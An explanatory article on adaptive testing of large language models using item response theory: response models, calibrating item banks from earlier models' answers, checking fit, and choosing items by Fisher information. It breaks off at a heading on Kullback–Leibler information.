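# Adaptive testing of large language models: choosing benchmark items by Fisher information and updating the ability estimate

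## What an adaptive test is and the response model behind it

A computerized adaptive test is an exam that a computer assembles as the examinee takes it. Each answer updates the estimate of the examinee's ability, which determines the next question. Researchers in educational testing developed the method in the second half of the twentieth century, and large exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL have used it. Since 2025, researchers have applied it at scale to large language models, with a model as the examinee and questions from existing benchmarks. An *item* is one benchmark question or task with a score, usually right or wrong. The *item bank* is the pool of items the test draws from.

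The reason for adaptive testing is mostly cost. An ordinary benchmark gives every item to every model and reports the share of right answers. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running one language model through HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, at more than 4,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 in fees for a commercial model. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the Hugging Face platform, had about 29,000 items. Much of that money is spent on items whose results are almost certain in advance, such as hundreds of easy items for a strong model or hundreds of hard ones for a weak model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, notes that if a model gets a question right (or wrong) 99% of the time, asking it again reveals almost nothing about the model's ability.

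A shorter fixed list helps only partly, because different items are uninformative for different models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training and examined which items of HellaSwag, a commonsense sentence-completion benchmark, would be most informative at each point. The most informative items were very easy early in training and very difficult by the end.

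### The loop

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system that follows the usual procedure. The program starts with an ability estimate of 0, the middle of the scale, and picks the item whose difficulty is closest to it. It scores the model's answer, re-estimates ability from all the answers so far, and computes a standard error, which estimates the typical size of the error in the ability estimate. The test ends once the standard error falls below a preset threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. Otherwise, the program ranks the unused items by how informative they are at the current estimate, draws one at random from the top five, and repeats the process.

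On HellaSwag, this took 41 of the 5,600 items. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. Other systems change single parts of the loop. The system from Hofmann's group, for instance, stops after a fixed number of items.

In a toy example from Zhuang and colleagues, a model that misses an item of difficulty 0.8 and solves one of difficulty 0.6 probably has an ability between the two. The inference is uncertain because a capable model sometimes misses an easy item and a weak one sometimes guesses a hard one correctly. The test therefore needs a rule that gives the probability of a correct answer for any model on any item.

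### Three logistic models

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that supply such a rule. The simplest member is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one three units above succeeds 95%. Many writers call this the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, and some versions include a steepness that all items share.

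The two-parameter model (2PL) gives each item its own steepness, the discrimination a:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

With a large a, the chance of success climbs from near 0 to near 1 over a short stretch of ability, so the item separates models just below b from models just above it. With a small a, the curve is flat, and strong and weak models do almost equally well. A negative a means that weaker models do better, which usually points to a fault in the item. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, found that the item with the most negative a in the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD was a question about why demand for rentals fell, for which the answer key had "demand for higher quality housing increased".

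Multiple-choice items bring a further complication, because a model that knows nothing still gets some of them right. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor c:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The chance of success never drops below c, however low the ability. With four options, blind guessing alone would give a c of about 0.25, but models also reach right answers in other ways, so c has to be estimated from data. The difficulty b is now the ability at which the chance of success is midway between c and 1.

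Take an item with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, and a model with ability θ = 1. The gap θ − b is 0.5, and multiplying by a gives 0.75. Next, e to the power −0.75 is 0.472, and 1/(1 + 0.472) is 0.679. Without a floor the model would therefore succeed 68% of the time. With the floor, the chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.679 = 0.76. The same arithmetic for other abilities gives these chances of success:

| Ability θ | Rasch (b = 0.5) | 2PL (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) | 3PL (a = 1.5, b = 0.5, c = 0.25) |
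|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The choice among the three affects how right answers count toward the final score. Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers on a given set of items contains all the information in the responses about θ. Two language models that each answer 30 of the same 50 items correctly therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever 30 they were. Under the 2PL model, a right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so the two estimates can differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, concludes that anyone who reports plain accuracy on a leaderboard as a complete summary of ability has implicitly assumed that the Rasch model fits, usually without checking.

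Researchers have extended this family of models for benchmarks. Rodriguez and colleagues added an upper limit on the probability of success, for items so badly written that even the best system cannot reliably solve them. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) modeled tasks such as translation and summarization, where the score is a fraction between 0 and 1. Their logistic curve gives the expected score μ, and actual scores are normally distributed around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ). The constant k equals 1/a², so noisier scoring corresponds to lower discrimination. A normal distribution can produce scores below 0 or above 1, but they accept this because the variance shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1.

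### Why different items can lead to one scale

Two models that take an adaptive test may have no items in common, and raw accuracy is no use for comparing them. The selection rule gives each model items it has roughly an even chance of solving, so strong and weak models both get middling percentages. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an LLM agent under continuing development, warns for this reason that the pass rate on the selected questions need not be close to the pass rate on the full benchmark.

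Unlike accuracy, ability can be compared between models that answered different items, because it is on the same scale as item difficulty. Suppose model A solves half of a set of items with difficulty 1, and model B solves half of a set with difficulty −1. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but A's ability must be near 1 and B's near −1, because the Rasch model predicts a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty.

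The algebra behind this is short. Under the Rasch model the odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal e to the power (θ − b). Divide A's odds on some item by B's odds on the same item, and the difficulty cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\theta_A-b}}{e^{\theta_B-b}} = e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

For abilities of 1 and −1, the odds ratio is e², or about 7.4, on every item in the bank, so any set of items with known difficulties can be used to estimate the gap. In the 2PL model, b still cancels, but the ratio becomes e to the power a(θ_A − θ_B), so the same gap in ability changes the odds more on items with a higher a. With a guessing floor, b no longer cancels exactly. Different items can still lead to the same θ in both models, as long as the item parameters are right and the response model fits.

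The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is *local independence*: once ability is fixed, knowing the answer to one item does not help anyone predict the answer to another. In symbols, the probability of a whole series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$P(Y_1,\dots,Y_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(Y_j \mid \theta)$$

An adaptive test multiplies probabilities in this way whenever it updates its estimate, so it treats each answer as independent evidence. If two items are nearly identical, the second answer adds almost no information, but the calculation gives it full weight, so the standard error is too small. Questions about a shared reading passage often cause the same problem.

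All three models above also assume that a single ability dimension accounts for the differences between test-takers. If a bank mixes mathematics with programming, and two language models are each strong in one and weak in the other, which gets the higher θ depends on the mix of items the test draws. One remedy is to give each language model several abilities, as multidimensional IRT does, and another is to narrow the bank. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate one-dimensional scale for each of their six benchmarks did better than either a multidimensional model or a single scale across all six.

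Researchers can test part of this directly on language models. A person who has seen a question remembers it, so an examiner gets only one independent answer per item. A language model that keeps no memory between calls and samples its output at random can answer the same item a hundred times, and the share of right answers estimates P. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes using such repeated runs to check whether the order of the models, and the gaps between them, stay the same from item to item. If the order changes, no single number can rank the models. If only the gaps change, the ranking still holds, but distances on the scale are not meaningful.

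### What a value of θ means

The zero of the ability scale is a convention, because adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves each gap θ − b, and so each predicted probability, unchanged. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* describes the usual choice, which is to set zero at the average ability of the calibration sample (the earlier test-takers whose answers supplied the item parameters). If the unit is that sample's standard deviation, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above its average. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 2 is not "twice as able" as a model at 1. If an item bank's parameters come from the models of 2023, its zero is the average ability of those models, which may be a poor reference point for a model released three years later.

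The term "ability" and the symbol θ come from testing people and suggest a trait inside the examinee, but the procedure does not require one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* adopts a demanding definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which an instrument measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in responses. Good statistical fit cannot establish that these conditions hold. For example, if a coding benchmark has leaked into training data, the answers may fit a single dimension well, and that dimension may be memorization rather than coding ability.

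Researchers who use these methods disagree about how much to read into θ. Zhuang and colleagues want evaluation to uncover latent traits, such as the "medical ability" behind a score on medical questions. They argue that AI systems behave uniformly enough for this to work, because most language models share an architecture, a training objective and probably much of their training data, but they concede that the field may yet need its own "machine psychometrics". Balkır and colleagues use the statistics only to sample items efficiently and recover the ranking that a full run would have produced. This narrower reading is safer. Uniform behaviour is a good reason to expect one set of item parameters to serve many models, but widespread memorization of the same benchmarks would also make models look uniform. An adaptive score is best read as a measure of how well a model does on a particular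 item bank, relative to a particular group of earlier models.

### From school examinations to language models

Allan Birnbaum worked out the theory of the logistic models in the 1960s, and his chapters in Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) became the standard account. Stanford AIMS Lab also credits him with choosing items by Fisher information, the measure of informativeness that most adaptive tests still use. The idea of the adaptive test itself came from Lord, at the Educational Testing Service. His *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing* (1968) defined a tailored test as one that selects each item based on the examinee's earlier responses, and compared simple rules for doing so. His *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing* (1969) examined ways of matching item difficulty to the ability inferred so far. Computers were then too slow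 to re-estimate ability properly between questions, so early researchers often looked for approximations, some of them on paper. In the simulations reported in Lord's *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability* (1977), a tailored test of 25 items was at least as good as a comparable conventional test of 50.

Machine-learning researchers took up IRT around 2016, at first to study which test items were hard or uninformative and later to select items adaptively. Song and Flach (2021), in *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing*, treated whole datasets as items and classifiers as examinees, so that researchers would need to test a new method on only a few datasets. In the same year, Rodriguez and colleagues fitted IRT models to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, with 161 systems and 11,873 items, and simulated choosing items adaptively to rank new systems.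 However, they summed each item's information over all the new systems, which produced one shared list of items rather than a separate test for each system.

Zhuang's group first posted its proposal to test each AI system adaptively in June 2023. In September 2025, Hofmann and colleagues estimated item parameters from 102 language models and tested checkpoints of six others during training. Their study drew on more than 13 million single-item evaluations. In November, Li and colleagues tested more than 3,000 finished models on five benchmarks. Work in 2026 has moved towards particular uses. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to medical questions, and *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* tries it on successive versions of a single agent.

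## Calibrating the item bank

An adaptive test needs the parameters of every item before it can choose the first item. Calibration estimates these parameters from a table of earlier answers, with one row per test-taker and one column per item. A cell holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is empty if the test-taker was not given the item. Calibration produces a difficulty for each item (plus a discrimination and a guessing floor, if the response model has them) and an ability estimate for each test-taker.

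The answers should come from runs under comparable conditions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined records from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. The ability estimates shifted systematically between the two evaluation protocols.

### From answers to parameters

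Nobody knows the abilities or the item parameters in advance, so calibration has to work out both from the same table. Balkır and colleagues use a shortcut that computes each difficulty from the item's average score p across the calibration models:

$$b = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

An item that 80% of the models solve gets a difficulty of −1.39, one that half of them solve gets 0, and one that 10% solve gets 2.20. The formula in effect treats every calibration model as having average ability, so when abilities vary widely, it puts easy and hard items too close to zero.

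*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the more common method, expectation–maximization. The program starts with provisional difficulties and assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. It calculates the probability of each ability level for each test-taker, picks the difficulties that best explain the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

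Extra parameters make the fit less stable. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) estimated about 80,000 parameters from the answers of 114 models, using two stages to avoid poor local solutions. They first estimated abilities from items whose results agreed with the overall ordering of the models, keeping difficulties between −2 and 2. Then they fixed the abilities and refitted each item separately.

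### Removing items before the fit

An item that every model solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank the models. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer. For ATLAS, Li and colleagues dropped items that more than 95% of models solve, and items whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.01. With thousands of models, a single right answer raises the standard deviation above that limit, so the rule removes a hard item only if no model solved it.

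A second filter looks at whether better models do better on the item. Li and colleagues used the point-biserial correlation between success on an item and total score:

$$r = \frac{\bar T_1 - \bar T_0}{s_T}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here T̄₁ and T̄₀ are the average total scores of the models that got the item right and wrong, s_T is the standard deviation of total scores, and p is the share of models that got the item right. ATLAS drops items with r below 0.1. Together, the filters kept 5,600 of HellaSwag's 10,042 items and 1,306 of the 1,319 items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

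Land and Bikel's results support this kind of filter. When they ranked items by how poorly success correlated with a model's accuracy on related items, 98 of the 100 worst had a wrong answer key, according to a language-model judge that compared several strong models' opinions. Their own indicator did better further down the list, with 95% precision in the top 200 against 88% for the correlation ranking. It fits two curves to the answers on each item, one in which the chance of success rises to 1 for the strongest models and one in which it falls to 0, and flags the item if the falling curve fits better.

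The correlation filter will also remove some sound but very difficult items. If only one model in a thousand solves an item, the square-root term is about 0.03, so the filter keeps the item only if the models that solve it score more than three standard deviations above the rest.

### Answers from other language models

Public leaderboards are the most convenient source of calibration data. Hofmann and colleagues took their 102 calibration models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and fitted a 2PL model. They excluded models trained further after pretraining and close relatives of the models they planned to test. Li and colleagues fitted a 3PL model using between 3,467 and 4,680 language models per benchmark.

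Fitting a 3PL model to thousands of items at once is slow, because computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of items. Li and colleagues therefore split each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 items and calibrated each block separately. HellaSwag needed 50 blocks, which by the cubic rule reduces computing time by a factor of 2,500. But each block then has its own ability scale, with its own zero and unit.

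*Linking* puts the blocks back on one scale. Every model in the table answered every item, so the models' abilities should have the same mean and spread in each block. Suppose the abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a reference block, but mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8 on another. Linking multiplies the second block's abilities and difficulties by 1.25 and subtracts 0.25, and it divides the discriminations by 1.25. An item with b = 2 and a = 1.5 becomes one with b = 2.25 and a = 1.2, and every predicted probability stays the same. In human exams, it is rare for everyone to answer every item, because people cannot sit thousands of questions.

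### Answers from people

The medical test in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* is calibrated on human answers instead. Its 2,815 multiple-choice questions come from a Chinese national examination for medical undergraduates, and more than 40,000 fourth- or fifth-year students supplied the answers. The parameter estimates are precise because there were so many respondents. The bank is also secret, so language models are less likely to have trained on its questions.

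Questions may not have the same order of difficulty for language models as for students. The study checked the response model only on students' answers. Its adaptive scores correlated at 0.988 with full-bank scores, but both use the same student-based parameters, so an error in those parameters could affect both alike. A comparison with scores on open-ended medical questions, which are outside the bank, is more informative. Adaptive scores correlated with these at about 0.83 for the 34 models still available. The scale therefore seems to order models sensibly, even if the difficulty estimates for individual questions are inaccurate.

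### Parameters predicted from the text

Both methods need many test-takers to answer each new question, so a larger bank requires more answers. Truong and colleagues tried to predict difficulty from a question's wording. They used the language model Llama-3-8B to turn each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, then trained a linear formula to predict the question's difficulty from that list. Their data covered 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets.

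They judged the result by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predicted difficulties did about as well as difficulties estimated from answers.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had less success with wording. They estimated item parameters with a neural network whose only input about each item was an identifying number. Replacing the number with a representation of the item's text lowered the AUC from 0.849 to 0.831. They argue that two questions can be similar in meaning and still differ as measuring instruments. The drop is small, so wording appears to carry a good deal of information about difficulty, but a value predicted from it is best treated as provisional until real answers are available.

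### How many test-takers are enough

The precision of an item's parameters depends on how many different test-takers answered it. Under the shortcut formula for difficulty, with right-or-wrong scores and N independent test-takers, the standard error is roughly

$$SE(b) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 100 models, the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty is 0.20 if half of them solve the item and 0.46 if 5% do. With 4,000 models, the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.07. Discrimination estimates also contain errors, which are especially harmful because the selection rule favours items whose discrimination was overestimated.

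Repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's answers but add no independent respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu point out. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 calibration models at four temperature settings (temperature controls how random the output is), which gave 68 rows per table. By this argument, those rows count as much closer to 17 independent respondents than to 68. Near-copies of a model cause a similar problem, so Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

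The minimum number of models needed for calibration depends on the item bank. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) varied this number. On six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, predictions of full scores were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at roughly 100. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, 25 models were enough.

A simpler response model is one way to cope with a small sample. Truong and colleagues tested 172 models and found that the 2PL and 3PL models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers to estimate the extra parameters. Zhou and colleagues fitted four parameters per item to the answers of only 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so many of their 41,871 items must share a pattern, and the answers cannot distinguish those items. When they refitted random subsets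 of the items, the parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the originals, but every refit used the same 12 models.

Calibration can also benefit from the probability a model gave to the correct option on a multiple-choice item, which some systems report. A probability of 0.9 carries more information than a score of "right". In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding test-takers with such probabilities improved the item parameters more than adding the same number with right-or-wrong answers. Many models cannot supply these probabilities, either because the provider hides them or because the model reasons at length before it answers.

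### What calibration costs

The main expense is running the calibration models on every item. Balkır and colleagues ran 68 full evaluations per dataset. Their adaptive test then used about 2% of the items, which saved about 98% of a full evaluation for each new model, so the savings covered the cost of calibration after about 70 adaptive evaluations (68 / 0.98 ≈ 69). On GovReport, a benchmark of summaries of government reports, calibration cost $248. Testing one more model cost $3.76 with all the items and about $0.07 with the adaptive test.

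Seventy evaluations is not many for a laboratory that tests every checkpoint and setting of a model under development. Using one temperature instead of four would reduce the number to about 17, perhaps with little loss of precision, since the repeated runs add few independent respondents. Calibration needs no new model runs where answers are already public. Truong and colleagues offer ready-made item difficulties for 22 HELM datasets in a post about their project.

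However, the break-even point assumes that the alternative is to run the whole benchmark. A random sample of items needs no calibration, so it is fairer to ask how much accuracy calibration adds over a random sample of the same size.

### Checking the fit

A fitting program returns parameters even if the response model is wrong for the data, so Li and colleagues checked the fit of their model, ATLAS, with RMSEA. Here this statistic measures how far the predicted frequencies of right answers, on single items and on pairs, differ from the observed ones. By convention, values below 0.05 are good and values up to 0.08 are acceptable. The values for ATLAS ranged from 0.044 (GSM8K) to 0.069 (TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions). Li and colleagues also computed RMSEA for two earlier short lists of items built with IRT, metabench and tinyBenchmarks. The values for metabench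 ranged from 0.042 to 0.139. Those for tinyBenchmarks were in the hundreds, which suggests that its fit had failed completely; tinyBenchmarks had estimated up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models.

The ATLAS figures are averages over separately calibrated blocks. They show that a single ability describes the answers within a block fairly well, but they might not reveal whether two blocks measure different things.

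Another approach is to predict hidden answers. Truong and colleagues hid 20% of the answers in their table, and a Rasch model with one ability per language model predicted them with an AUC of 0.83. Giving each language model a separate ability for each dataset raised the AUC to 0.87, so a single ability misses some differences in performance across datasets. Much of the predictive power came from question difficulty alone, because the table had about a thousand times more questions than language models. The AUC can therefore be high even when the ability estimates are poor.

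*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports close agreement between predicted and observed scores on safety benchmarks, with a root mean squared error of at most 0.04. Poor fit may be due to faulty items. In Land and Bikel's data, the remaining misfit was concentrated in the parts of benchmarks with many wrong answer keys.

### New families and later models

Item parameters can fit the calibration models well and still not suit other models. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a benchmark of science questions. In one experiment they withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which has a distinctive architecture, and calibrated on the other 3,296. In another they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of the adaptive ability estimate against the full-bank estimate, at three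 thresholds for ending the adaptive test.

| Test ends at a standard error of | Random split | Withheld family | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

Withholding one family made little difference, and at the two looser thresholds the error was even lower than with a random split. The groups of tested models also differ in ability, which may explain gaps of that size without any effect of transfer. Splitting by date made more difference, and at the strictest threshold the error for later models was 50% higher than with a random split. The experiment used only one cut-off date, so it cannot show how fast the error grows as a calibration ages.

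These errors may also understate the problem. The short test and the full-bank estimate use the same item parameters, so if those parameters are wrong for a new family, both estimates can be wrong together. A tougher check is to predict each model's raw accuracy on the whole benchmark from its short test, since raw accuracy does not depend on the parameters. At the strictest threshold, the error in this prediction rose from 3.2 percentage points with a random split to 4.4 for both the withheld family and the later models.

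Balkır and colleagues calibrated the item bank on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then ranked three models from other developers. Agreement with the full ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones), averaged 0.76, compared with 0.75 in their main experiment. This is weak evidence because three models form only three pairs.

### The ceiling of the bank

Later models are often stronger than those used for calibration, and a larger sample of the same calibration models would not make the bank precise enough to place them. If no calibration model solved an item, p is 0 and the difficulty formula gives infinity. Programs avoid this by setting a floor under p or a limit on b. With a floor of 0.01, for instance, every unsolved item gets a difficulty of 4.6, whether it was just beyond the best calibration model's ability or far beyond it. ATLAS deletes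 such items instead. Either way, the bank cannot distinguish levels of difficulty above the best calibration model's ability, so it cannot precisely place a new model that exceeds it.

Items that no model answers correctly may also be faulty. Land and Bikel treat unanimous disagreement with the answer key as a sign that the key is wrong, and the calibration answers alone are not enough to distinguish a very hard item from a faulty one.

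An item bank can have few items hard enough for the best models. Zhou and colleagues found that difficulties in 11 well-known benchmarks rarely exceeded 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3 had an estimated ability above 3.0. Under the Rasch model, a language model with an ability of 3.0 has about an 88% chance of solving an item of difficulty 1.0, and a higher chance of solving easier ones.

The medical bank has the same problem, although its parameters come from people. Its hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44, but OpenAI's o1 scored 2.25 on the full bank. o1 needed 73 questions to reach the required precision, compared with 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose ability of 0.25 is in a range where the bank has many items.

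An item bank can have a ceiling effect even when its ability estimates are widely spread. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, yet their fitted abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Models that close to a perfect score differ on few items, so there is little evidence for the distances between their ability estimates.

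### Extending a bank

Adding harder items raises a low ceiling. Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, choosing the best of 64 candidates each time. On requests outside the training data, the questions missed the requested difficulty by 0.15 on average, but the team used its own formula to predict each question's difficulty instead of estimating it from real answers. In a test with real answers, eight models outside the calibration sample took both original and generated questions for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, and the ability estimates from the two sets correlated at 0.81. This suggests that generated questions could replace worn-out items, but it does not show that the generator can write questions too hard for current models.

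New items also have to be on the same scale as the old ones. Refitting everything from scratch changes the old parameters, so earlier ability estimates are no longer comparable with new ones. Habba and colleagues used *fixed parameter calibration*, a standard solution from educational testing. They chose representative items, called anchors, from each existing benchmark and fixed their parameters. When they added a new benchmark, calibration models answered its items, and the program estimated the new items' parameters. The fixed anchor parameters kept the scale unchanged, and earlier models did not have to take the new benchmark.

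In experiments on more than 400 models, 100 anchors per benchmark predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error did not build up as the chain of benchmarks grew. Picking the items with the highest discrimination as anchors gave much larger errors than picking items spread across the range of difficulty and discrimination.

Habba and colleagues added their benchmarks in random order, so the new benchmarks were not systematically harder than the old ones. Calibration is more difficult when harder items are added to measure stronger models. The models that can solve the new items are likely to get most of the old anchor items right, which leaves their abilities on the old scale uncertain and makes the difficulty estimates for the new items uncertain too.

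## Choosing the next item by Fisher information

Once the items in the bank have their parameters, most adaptive tests choose the unused item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate. Fisher information measures how much the answer to an item should reduce the uncertainty in that estimate, averaged over right and wrong answers. It is calculated from the response model, so a program can compute it for every item in the bank before the examinee answers any of them.

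### The information in one answer

Take one item under the 2PL model, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the response model gives to the observed answer, treated as a function of ability:

$$\ell(\theta) = y\log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)$$

The 2PL curve has the slope dP/dθ = aP(1 − P). Using this to differentiate the log-likelihood gives a short result:

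$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = a\,(y-P)$$

This slope shows how strongly the answer pushes the ability estimate, and in which direction. It is positive after a right answer and negative after a wrong one, and it is largest when the answer is a surprise. At the true ability the two directions cancel out on average, so Fisher information uses the average of the square instead:

$$I(\theta) = E\left[a^2(y-P)^2\right] = a^2P(1-P)$$

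The last step holds because P(1 − P) is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is −a²P(1 − P), so the Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), also measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. When it curves more sharply, fewer abilities are compatible with the answer.

The product P(1 − P) has its maximum of 1/4 at P = 1/2, and in the 2PL model P is 1/2 when θ = b. An item's information therefore reaches its peak of a²/4 when ability equals the item's difficulty. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak but makes it narrower. The area under the information curve is only a, because integrating a²P(1 − P) over θ is the same as integrating a over P from 0 to 1.

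Under local independence, the information from separate items adds up. After many items, the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

$$SE(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\hat\theta)}}$$

A total information of 25, for example, gives a standard error of 0.2. The item with the most information reduces this standard error the most.

### What a guessing floor changes

In the 3PL model, let P\* be the chance of success without the floor, so that P = c + (1 − c)P\*. The information becomes

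$$I(\theta) = a^2P^*(1-P^*)\cdot\frac{P-c}{P}$$

The floor multiplies the 2PL information by (P − c)/P, which is always less than 1. For a very weak model, P is barely above c and the fraction is close to 0, because nearly every right answer is a lucky guess. For a very strong model, the fraction approaches 1 − c. The floor thus removes more information below b than above it, and this moves the peak upward:

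$$\theta_{\max} = b + \frac{1}{a}\log\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8c}}{2}$$

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a guessing floor of c = 0.25 moves the information peak from an ability of 0.5 to 0.71 and lowers it from 0.56 to 0.35. A model with an ability of 0.71 solves the item 68% of the time. At abilities of −1.5 and 2.5, both two units from b, the 2PL information would be 0.10. With the floor, it is 0.013 at −1.5 and 0.075 at 2.5. Multiple-choice items that are too hard for a model are therefore much less useful than items that are too easy by the same amount.

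### A first choice from five items

The table uses a bank of five items to show how the rule behaves. It gives each item's information at an ability of 0, where most tests start, and at an ability of 2. Only one column includes a guessing floor, which is 0.25 for every item.

| Item | a | b | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0, with floor | Information at θ = 2 |
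|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

At θ = 0 the rule picks B, although A's difficulty matches the estimate exactly. B's difficulty is half a unit above the estimate, which reduces P(1 − P) from 0.25 to 0.22, but its discrimination multiplies that by 2.25. C is also more informative than A, although a model with θ = 0 would solve it only 12% of the time. A is not the best choice at any ability between −3 and 3. D is the most informative item below about −0.8, B from there to 0.16, C from 0.16 to 1.84, and E above that.

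With a guessing floor, B still ranks first, but C drops from second to fourth. Under the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination, so the rule picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the ability estimate.

### When the ability estimate is still poor

The program computes information at the estimated ability, but an item's usefulness depends on its information at the true ability. Suppose a model with a true ability of 2 starts the test with an estimate of 0. The program chooses item B, which provides information of only 0.19 at an ability of 2. Item E, which ranked last at the estimate of 0, would have provided 0.49.

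Chang and Ying's central objection to maximum information, in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (1996), is that Fisher information is local. It measures how well an item separates one ability from others very close to it. The justification for using it assumes a long test, whose ability estimate is already near the truth. Adaptive tests are meant to be short, so a large share of their items may be chosen before the estimate is that close.

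The simplest precaution is to start with an item of medium difficulty, as Li and colleagues do with ATLAS. This keeps early choices from drifting toward very high or low abilities before there is any evidence. Because ATLAS picks its first item by difficulty alone, it would start with A instead of B in the five-item bank. Hofmann and colleagues' system gives every model the same first item because every test starts from the same ability estimate.

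A warm-up set is another precaution. Balkır and colleagues start at the median difficulty of the bank and require at least 10 items per model before the test can end. This prevents hasty conclusions about which model is better, but it does not prevent poor choices among the first few items, because they choose those by maximum information too. A short fixed list that covers a range of difficulties would be better at preventing poor early choices, although some of its items would turn out to be far too easy or too hard.

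Other remedies change the selection rule itself. One is to average an item's information over all the abilities that are still plausible:

$$\bar I_j = \int I_j(\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{answers so far})\,d\theta$$

Here p is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each ability after the answers so far. When the posterior is very wide, the average depends mainly on the area under the information curve, which equals a, so a steep item's advantage is proportional to a instead of a². Chang and Ying mention an earlier variant by Veerkamp and Berger that averages over a confidence interval.

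#### Kullback–Leibler information

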